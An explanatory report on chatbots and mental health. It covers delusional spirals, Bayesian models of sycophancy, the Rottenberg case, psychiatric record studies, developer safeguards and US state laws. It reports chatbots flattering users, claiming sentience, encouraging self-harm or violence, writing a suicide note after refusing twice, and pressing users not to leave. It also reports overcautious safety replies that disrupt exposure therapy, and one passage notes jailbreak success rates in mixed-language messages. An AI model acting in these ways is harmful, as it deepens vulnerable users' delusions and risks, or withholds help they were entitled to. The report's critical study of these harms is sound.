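Less qualified helpers might do worse. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier study by members of the Brown team, compared language models with human peer counsellors. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, the models followed the methods of cognitive behavioural therapy more closely but showed less empathy and cultural understanding. None of the four main studies tested friends or relatives, whom many people would turn to instead. Weilnhammer and colleagues reject comparisons with untrained people. They argue that a product which is always available, and which many people regard as an authority, should avoid known harmful patterns whether or not an untrained person would. This is a reasonable demand of developers, but people deciding whom to confide in still need to know how chatbots compare with friends and relatives.

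The most serious limitation is that none of these tests measures harm. A user may follow a bad reply, argue with it or ignore it. The review by Diel and colleagues included only one survey on mental health support, which suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Vignette tests can't show whether chatbots caused the deaths and delusions reported after long use, because the people in danger in the vignettes are imaginary.

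Morrin adds that even a real transcript doesn't reliably show a person's state of mind. A calm person and someone close to a crisis can write similar messages, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Harm can also occur even if every reply would pass a test that grades only the words. For example, someone who talks to a polite and sensible chatbot until four every morning may lose sleep, withdraw from friends and become ill.

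## Whether chatbots cause delusions and suicides

Some people have become deluded, and some have died by suicide, after weeks or months of talking to a chatbot. Chatbot-linked delusions are false beliefs that form or worsen during long chatbot use. The press calls them "AI psychosis", though psychosis usually also involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations and disordered thought. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that the term is not an established diagnosis. There is reasonable evidence that chatbots sometimes worsen delusions, but much less that they make healthy people deluded or cause suicides that would not otherwise have happened.

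### Four different claims

People who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown may mean any of several things.

| Claim about the chatbot | What the claim implies |
|---|---|
| It caused the harm | Without the chatbot, the person would have stayed well |
| It worsened the harm | Without the chatbot, the person would still have been ill, but less severely |
| It delayed help | Without the chatbot, the person would have told someone sooner |
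| It failed to prevent the harm | A better reply would have protected the person |

The first three claims compare using the chatbot with using no chatbot, and the last compares it with using a better one. A chatbot can therefore fail to prevent a death that would also have happened without it. More than one claim can be true of the same case.

### How a suspicion could grow

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbot-linked delusions can develop through a similar process between a person and a chatbot, even if the chatbot has no beliefs of its own.

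Suppose Daniel, who lives alone, notices that his colleagues have gone to lunch without him. He asks a chatbot whether they are trying to exclude him. Because its training rewarded agreement, the chatbot tells him that his feelings make sense and suggests that his colleagues may see him as a rival. Daniel takes this as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider. He starts to notice things that fit it, such as a closed door or a meeting nobody mentioned, and reports them to the chatbot.

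The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. As the conversation fills with suspicions, a suspicious reply becomes more likely, and each one gives Daniel more to be suspicious about. He comes to feel that only the chatbot understands him and avoids his colleagues, so he has nobody to tell him that the lunch was a last-minute idea. A friend might have grown tired of the subject or argued with him, but if the chatbot disagrees, Daniel can start a new conversation.

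Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are already vulnerable. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more likely to be lonely. The part of the theory about emotional attachment is less certain. They cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent, and seeing it as conscious mattered less.

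The researchers tested the theory only in simulation. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations about the missed lunch. The simulated users began with different degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six manners, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. When either wrote a more paranoid message, the other tended to reply with more paranoia, even after the researchers allowed for how paranoid the one replying had already been.

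This is some evidence that chatbots adapt to a suspicious user, but very weak evidence that users adapt to chatbots, because language models played the users too. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

### How agreement could mislead a rational person

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that even a perfect reasoner could make Daniel's mistake. Their model uses Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief in light of new evidence.

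Suppose Daniel's colleagues aren't plotting against him, but he starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they are. Each day he gives the chatbot two office emails, and it comments on one of them. Forty per cent of emails look suspicious, whereas 60 per cent would if there were a plot.

A suspicious email is 1.5 times more likely if there is a plot than if there isn't (60 divided by 40), so each one the chatbot mentions should multiply the odds of a plot by 1.5, and each innocent one should divide them by 1.5. If the chatbot mentions only suspicious emails, Daniel's confidence grows quickly.

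| Suspicious emails in a row | Odds of a plot | Daniel's confidence in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99% |

Daniel's arithmetic is correct. His only mistake is to assume that the chatbot selects emails at random, when it selects whichever one supports what he has just said.

A chatbot that makes things up can always give Daniel a suspicious email, but a truthful one can also mislead him. At least one of the two emails will look suspicious on 64 per cent of days (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If Daniel voices his suspicion every day for 100 days, a truthful but agreeable chatbot will show him about 64 suspicious emails and 36 innocent ones. He would learn the truth from an impartial chatbot, which would show him about 40 suspicious emails and 60 innocent ones.

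In the model, someone who is 70 per cent sure of a plot voices that suspicion 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise says that his colleagues are probably innocent. The chatbot agrees with him either way. Some simulated users therefore become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending largely on early luck. With the numbers used here, a truthful chatbot that always agrees will on average push Daniel further into error once his confidence in the plot passes about 71 per cent.

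Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, half the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, more users reached that point than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the risk but did not remove it.

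Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the risk, but did not remove it. These users learned to discount what the chatbot told them, much as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest real people do. Moderate flattery could still mislead them because it was hard to tell from honest agreement. Heavier flattery was easier to detect, so the risk fell again once about 60 per cent of replies were sycophantic.

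The model has two important limits. Its users learn about the world only from the chatbot, whereas Daniel could ask a colleague about the lunch, so it describes isolated people better than it describes most users. Its users would also change their minds after enough innocent emails, but psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. The model can therefore explain how a sane person might come to believe something strange, but not how that belief becomes a delusion.

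### Individual cases

In one of the best-known cases, which Chandra and colleagues retell from the *New York Times*, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by "unplugging his mind". On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, yet the delusion continued. He survived. Ketamine can distort a person's sense of reality, so the chatbot may not have been the only cause.

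NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a less dangerous case. ChatGPT told Micky Small, a screenwriter in California, that she would meet her soulmate on 27 April, just before sunset, on a bench overlooking the sea. She checked the place beforehand, as a sceptic would advise, and couldn't find the bench. The chatbot explained this away by saying it had got the location slightly wrong, and sent her to a beach a mile away. NPR reports that she spent two months in this "rabbit hole".

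The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their patients' experiences to the *New York Times*, and that most of the accounts were negative. These counts don't measure how common the problem is, because people who have been harmed are more likely to contact a support group, and clinicians with an alarming story are more likely to talk to a reporter.

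Psychiatrists consider other causes more carefully in their case reports. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis followed drug use. The chatbot reinforced the delusions, but the clinicians saw it as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A detailed case report can establish what the patient believed, what the chatbot replied and in what order, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

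### Psychiatric records

Hospital records cover everyone a service treats, so they can show how common such cases are among its patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, led the first large study to use records this way, published in February 2026. His team searched the notes of patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, then read the notes that matched. A later study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), used a similar method at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, but included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

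| | Danish study | Vanderbilt study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose records were searched | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients apparently harmed by chatbot use | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Type of harm | Delusions in 11, suicidality or self-harm in 6, eating disorders in 5, others | Worsening psychosis in all 28 |

The Danish team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness. About the same number had apparently been harmed. The study can't show which effect was larger, because the notes rarely recorded how much difference the chatbot made.

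Both studies counted only the chatbot problems that clinicians noticed and wrote down. They probably missed many cases, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true rates could be well above the reported percentages. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". He attributes part of the rise in cases to greater awareness among staff. Some recorded cases may also be mistaken, if a clinician blamed a chatbot for a delusion that would have worsened anyway.

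The Vanderbilt study is more informative about what the chatbots did. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three patients who were previously healthy. They based these judgments on medical notes and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated, but the results suggest that chatbots worsen existing symptoms much more often than they cause new ones.

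Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with only three of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots in the early phase of the illness. Alternatively, clinicians may take a fuller history from new patients and so be more likely to hear about a chatbot. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a person who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more.

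Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The model may have contributed, but 57 per cent of the study period came after its release, and chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were both growing quickly. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causation.

Østergaard's team also emphasises that its study doesn't prove a causal link. But Østergaard thinks doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Warning these patients is reasonable even without proof of cause, since a warning to such a small group would do little harm.

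### What the chat logs contain

Records describe chatbot use only briefly, so researchers have also studied the conversations themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. Another language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model agreed with people only moderately, but about as well as people agreed with one another.

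More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were very important, and in 21.2 per cent it implied that it was conscious. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient and expressed affection for it. About half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light.

The logs support part of Dohnány's theory. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

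In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent, about seven messages. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 16.7 per cent. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17 per cent in one place and a third in others.

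The main weakness is that Moore and colleagues had no logs from comparable people who stayed well. Chatbots flatter most of their users, so the high rate of flattery in the logs doesn't explain why these 19 users became deluded and millions of others did not. The 19 also volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. The logs are strong evidence that chatbots affirmed and elaborated delusions, but much weaker evidence that the delusions would not have developed without them.

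*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models on transcripts from 18 such users. Unlike vignette tests, it gives each model a real conversation history and measures how often the model's replies contain behaviours linked to delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed these behaviours, but they were continuing conversations that an older chatbot had already led astray, and they might never have reached that point by themselves.

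### What OpenAI's figures mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that each week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million but doesn't revise these estimates. If the percentages still hold, they amount to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

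Some users would be suicidal in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Suppose 2 per cent of users go through a period of suicidal planning or intent each year, lasting eight weeks on average. In any one week, 0.31 per cent of users would be in such a period (2 × 8 ÷ 52). If half of them told ChatGPT about it that week, OpenAI would find signs of it in 0.15 per cent of users, which matches its actual estimate, even though the chatbot in this example has harmed nobody.

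But if 1 per cent of users had such a period each year, each period lasted four weeks and a quarter of those users told ChatGPT, the expected figure would be only 0.02 per cent, or about 170,000 people. OpenAI's estimate would then be nearly eight times as high. Even that gap would not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because people in despair may be more likely than others to use something free, private and available all night.

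The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 800 of every million users are planning suicide and OpenAI's software detects 640 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.09 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 900 people. The software would then flag 0.15 per cent of users, and most of them would not be planning suicide. OpenAI hasn't published the error rates that would show how close this example is to the truth.

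The 0.15 per cent figure therefore roughly measures how many users need help. It suggests that a very large number of people in danger talk to ChatGPT, so the quality of its replies matters. It can't show whether those replies make people more or less suicidal, because it would be the same if ChatGPT had harmed some users and helped an equal number.

The same problem arises with suicides. If 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year (again an assumption), 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would do so even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. Someone confiding in ChatGPT before dying is therefore not evidence that it contributed to the death, but its replies may be. But if ChatGPT increased the rate by 1 per cent, 900 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the change in national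 statistics.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows how hard it is to judge a single case, even with a complete record of the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her messages, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with reporters.

Rottenberg was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who had left her job to travel. In autumn 2024 she was anxious and sleeping badly, and moved in with her parents, who found her a therapist and doctors. She used ChatGPT mostly for recipes and job applications, but she also gave it instructions from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. She told it she was having suicidal thoughts. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious these thoughts were. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her family learned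 about the conversations months later.

ChatGPT responded to what she told it by advising her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact a crisis line. But it also answered her questions about medicines as if it were qualified to. When she asked it to write a suicide note, it refused twice and then wrote one.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. A therapist who knew about her suicidal thoughts would have asked about them first, including when they had come that day and what had happened just before. Whiteside also thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Whiteside's assessment is good evidence that ChatGPT failed to do things that might have protected Rottenberg, though nobody can know whether they would have.

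Reiley also believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people, and that "she might be alive today". Her claim that the chatbot delayed help fits the trials in which personal conversations with a chatbot made people less inclined to confide in humans. But Reiley also describes how ashamed her daughter was of struggling, and shame might have kept her silent even without a chatbot. Nothing in NPR's account suggests that ChatGPT caused her daughter's suicidal thoughts.

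OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told NPR that it had since strengthened ChatGPT's responses. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

### The lawsuits

Other families have sued. Two of the most widely reported deaths are those of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who used Character.ai, and Adam Raine, 16, who used ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI at once, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had combined several such cases into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

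The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026. It describes one in which a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October accusing OpenAI of negligence.

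These are allegations, not findings. A complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose the most damaging parts of a conversation. OpenAI argues that initial filings often leave out important circumstances and asks people to reserve judgment. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but excerpts can mislead. Rottenberg's log, for example, contains both the note and ChatGPT's recommendation of a crisis line, and someone who saw only one would not know about the other.

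Some of the claims are also harder to prove than others. A court can establish from chat logs what a chatbot wrote, and it can judge whether the company took reasonable care. It is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, and a settlement would leave that undecided. Even a verdict for a family would concern only one death, so it could not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

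The lawsuits could still improve the evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over complete logs and internal records. Moore and colleagues, who had to rely on volunteers, have asked companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Borderline cases would be especially useful because they include people who showed similar warning signs but came to no harm.

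## Whether better design and regulation reduce the harm

Some developers and researchers blame most of the harm on design choices, such as which replies a company rewards in training and what its software does when a user mentions suicide. If they are right, companies can reduce the harm without taking away a source of comfort. Their best evidence is that similar products behave very differently, so the faults of some can't be an inevitable result of confiding in a machine. Five companion apps often pressured users who said goodbye, but the wellness companion Flourish didn't do so in any of 200 tests. In the *Nature Medicine* audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave far fewer seriously unsafe replies than the other eight models.

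### What OpenAI reports

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. It estimated that this reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in tests, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent for prompts about psychosis, and from 77 to 91 per cent for prompts about suicide.

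OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the tests and chose the prompts. It picked difficult ones, so the 9 per cent doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails one in eleven of the suicidal people who talk to it. The large gain on psychosis partly reflects a poor starting point. OpenAI reports that clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, but any two clinicians agreed only about three quarters of the time.

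OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, so millions of people had used the weaker version by then. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, an outside commentary, called the measures good ideas. It would have objected to many details if Anthropic had adopted them for Claude, but it accepted that OpenAI's models might need blunt rules and considered clumsy action better than none.

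### Training against sycophancy

Developers can train a model on examples of good advice that doesn't simply take the user's side. Anthropic did this with relationship advice, then found half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for such advice. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects. This is encouraging, because agreement seems to do the most damage in private quarrels and no developer can write examples for every kind of problem. But Anthropic measured the model's replies, not their effect on users, so it is unclear whether less flattering replies change what people do, such as whether they apologise after a quarrel.

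Flattery is harder to correct once it has begun in a conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that the models it released in late 2025 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Anthropic then gave the new models real conversations in which an older Claude had already been sycophantic, and asked them to continue. Opus 4.5 changed course only 10 per cent of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth, since Haiku pushed back more, sometimes so much that users might find it excessive.

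Naveed and Fain's participants were also less satisfied with a chatbot that put accuracy first, so a company that trains its chatbot to be less sycophantic may have to accept lower customer satisfaction.

### Detecting a crisis

Many chatbots use a separate program, called a classifier, to look for signs of danger in a conversation. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the app may show a helpline number or switch the conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

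Anthropic's tests suggest that newer models reply better to suicidal users, but that the results depend heavily on how hard the test is. The table shows how often two Anthropic models replied appropriately.

| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A scripted conversation with several messages | 56% | 86% |
| A real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 70% |

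A test with single messages would have shown almost no difference between the models and suggested that Anthropic had little left to fix. The last test is the hardest because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. It is also the closest to the situation of someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks.

OpenAI has tried to address risk that builds up slowly by giving ChatGPT "safety summaries". According to OpenAI, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the safeguard doesn't seem to spoil ordinary conversations. The company also says that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered across many messages, and that recognising them is a difficult, long-term challenge.

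A classifier with a low threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts someone who says her commute is killing her. The balance between missed cases and false alarms may also differ between languages. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attempts to get around models' safeguards succeeded 9 per cent of the time in English and 69 per cent in messages that mixed languages. Those were deliberate attacks, but someone who naturally switches between Hindi and English may get weaker protection for the same reason.

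Detection is useful only if the response helps. ChatGPT advised Sophie Rottenberg to see a professional, but she was already seeing one and hiding how serious her thoughts were. A referral does little for someone who knows where to find help but is ashamed to ask for it.

### Bringing in a person

A clinician who reads the conversation can do more than a helpline number can. Staff stepped in 28 times during the Therabot trial, but the trial had no group of users without supervision, so nobody knows how many people would have come to harm without these interventions.

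Such review is hard to provide for hundreds of millions of users. By OpenAI's estimates, roughly 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each would take clinicians 225,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 5,600 people, and there are already too few clinicians. They would also be reading the private messages of people who may have chosen a chatbot so that no human would see what they wrote.

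Companies can limit their workload by reviewing only some cases. When a user or someone else reports a concern that Anthropic's automated systems have missed, the company has procedures for judging how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. This is practical, but it depends on somebody noticing the risk, and Rottenberg's family learned of her chatbot conversations only after her death.

### Reminders and breaks

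Laws in New York and California require companion chatbots to remind some users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. California's rule applies to minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break, according to the summary of existing law in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI shows break reminders to ChatGPT users of any age during long sessions.

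Reminders probably don't do much by themselves. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine, and telling people that a political message came from AI didn't make it less persuasive. Reminders may matter more for people who have begun to think that their chatbot is conscious, as all 19 users in the delusion logs did. But users may discount a reminder at the edge of the screen when the chatbot is telling them it loves them. Washington State has a more direct rule that requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

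A break prompt after three hours will also miss most heavy use. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes at a time, six times a day, will never see it. And if a user does take the advice and says goodbye, a companion like those in the farewell study may ask her to stay. Training the chatbot to accept a goodbye would probably help more.

### Protections for minors

Rules for children require companies to know which users are children. An app can ask users for their age, check an identity document or estimate age from how someone writes and behaves. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that a system identifies 90 of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. Ten children would get the adult version and 45 adults would get the children's version, so a third of the people treated as children would be adults. Those adults could prove their age with an identity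 document, but some people confide in a chatbot because it doesn't know who they are.

OpenAI's plans for parental controls included letting parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. Nearly two thirds of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so an alert could sometimes be how a parent first learns of a problem.

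Alerting parents could also stop a teenager from confiding in anyone. A girl who is afraid of her father may say less to a chatbot if she knows it could alert him, and a false alarm could start the quarrel she feared. Some teenagers will open an account their parents don't know about. A company's count of alerts sent can't show whether the alerts protect more teenagers than they silence.

### How a safeguard can hurt

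Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026) that reminders could make isolated people feel worse. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she has nobody else could be hurt by being told, at her lowest moment, that it doesn't care about her. They did not test this in an experiment. The closest evidence is from the month-long British trial, in which people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. But that result concerns a chatbot's whole manner, and a tactful reminder from a warm chatbot might do no harm.

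Morrin and a psychologist in the Brown University study both warned that abrupt refusals carry a similar risk, though neither could show that a refusal had harmed a real user.

BN and colleagues found that models also interrupted a treatment that is supposed to be upsetting. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient recounts a frightening memory in detail while the therapist helps her keep her attention on it. She learns that she can survive the distress and doesn't have to avoid the memory. If the therapist soothes her too early, she may learn instead that she needed rescuing.

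The researchers gave four models 250 moments from simulated therapy of this kind. In one, a client relives a car crash, frozen and shaking as traffic comes towards her. The reference answer asks her to rate her distress, which keeps her in the memory. Qwen 3.5 told her that she was safe and asked her to breathe slowly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded similarly and added that she could contact the emergency services or a crisis line.

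Three other language models scored each reply. The table shows the average scores for how well the replies suited the therapy, where 1 is best.

| Model | Routine (12 cases) | Distressed (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
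| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

All the models except GPT-OSS-20B acknowledged the client's distress almost every time, so a test of empathy would have missed the problem. The judges most often objected that the model had drawn the client back to the present too soon. In 49 cases Gemini responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency. It told a client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

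The models also disrupted some cognitive behavioural therapy exercises. One model completed 92 per cent of the exercises, but only 71 per cent when the client's thoughts became more severe. Sonnet 4.6 did well in exposure therapy, but its score for keeping safety language out of these exercises fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

BN and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards a model for being soothing and cautious in general. That is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways, including size, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Safety training evidently doesn't have to have this effect, since Sonnet 4.6 has had it too and accounted for only 2 of the 274 objections about misplaced crisis resources. The drop at imminent risk is based on only six cases, and the judges often disagreed about what suited the therapy, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4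 giving 0.90.

The same reply could be right in another setting. If a woman alone at home starts reliving an assault while talking to ChatGPT, nobody has prepared her for exposure therapy and nobody will be there when the conversation ends, so helping her calm down is probably the safer choice. The findings are a serious objection to putting general-purpose safety rules into a therapy chatbot, but a weak reason to remove them from ChatGPT.

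### What the American states forbid and require

States have passed laws quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. The five laws in the table show the main approaches. The details for Nevada and Utah come from Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a survey published by the maker of a wellbeing app.

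| Law | What it forbids | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Selling users' health information or messages; using messages to target advertisements | Telling users that the chatbot is an AI before first use, after seven days away and whenever they ask | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Presenting an AI as a therapist or doctor; offering one programmed to provide professional mental health care | State guidance on finding care and using AI safely | Up to $15,000 per violation |
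| Illinois, August 2025 | Offering therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Written consent before AI is used on recorded sessions | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, November 2025 | Running a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol | Referrals to crisis services; regular notices that it is an AI | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| California, January 2026 | Running a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol; sexually explicit material for minors | Referrals to crisis services; reminders and breaks for minors | Lawsuits by injured users |

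Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them, and a company that files a safety policy gains a legal defence if the state accuses it of a violation. Utah also bans companies from selling users' messages, which addresses the critics' concern about confidentiality. The bans on AI therapy mostly do not address that concern.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* goes furthest. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". That could cover much of what ChatGPT does, but the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to describe their chatbots as offering therapy, regardless of what the chatbots do.

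The Act also bars licensed therapists from letting AI communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy", or "detect emotions or mental states". They may still use it for scheduling, billing and notes. Jane, the imaginary patient whose therapist gave her a chatbot between sessions, could not have had that arrangement in Illinois, even though her therapist's supervision made it safer than using a chatbot alone.

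Published lists differ on how many states ban AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen counts only Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont as prohibiting AI therapy without a licensed professional, and describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence about advertising. Tobey and colleagues include Delaware and Maine among the states with mental health chatbot laws, but classify Colorado's as a companion chatbot law. Much of the disagreement is over whether forbidding a chatbot to call itself a therapist counts as a ban.

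Companion chatbot laws are more common, and Tobey and colleagues compare 12 of them, several of which take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon is unusual in expecting clinical expertise to guide the response when someone remains suicidal after seeing a helpline number, a situation simpler protocols don't address. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

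### California's vetoes and New York's new rules

California has rejected two broader bans. The Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it might amount to a total ban for minors. His fear was reasonable, because no company can prove that a language model will never produce a harmful reply.

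The other bill, SB 903, would have barred AI from providing or advertising therapy. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), it passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he thought its restrictions were too broad. For example, a professional would have had to approve routine screening results. He signed a narrower law that stops AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality rules.

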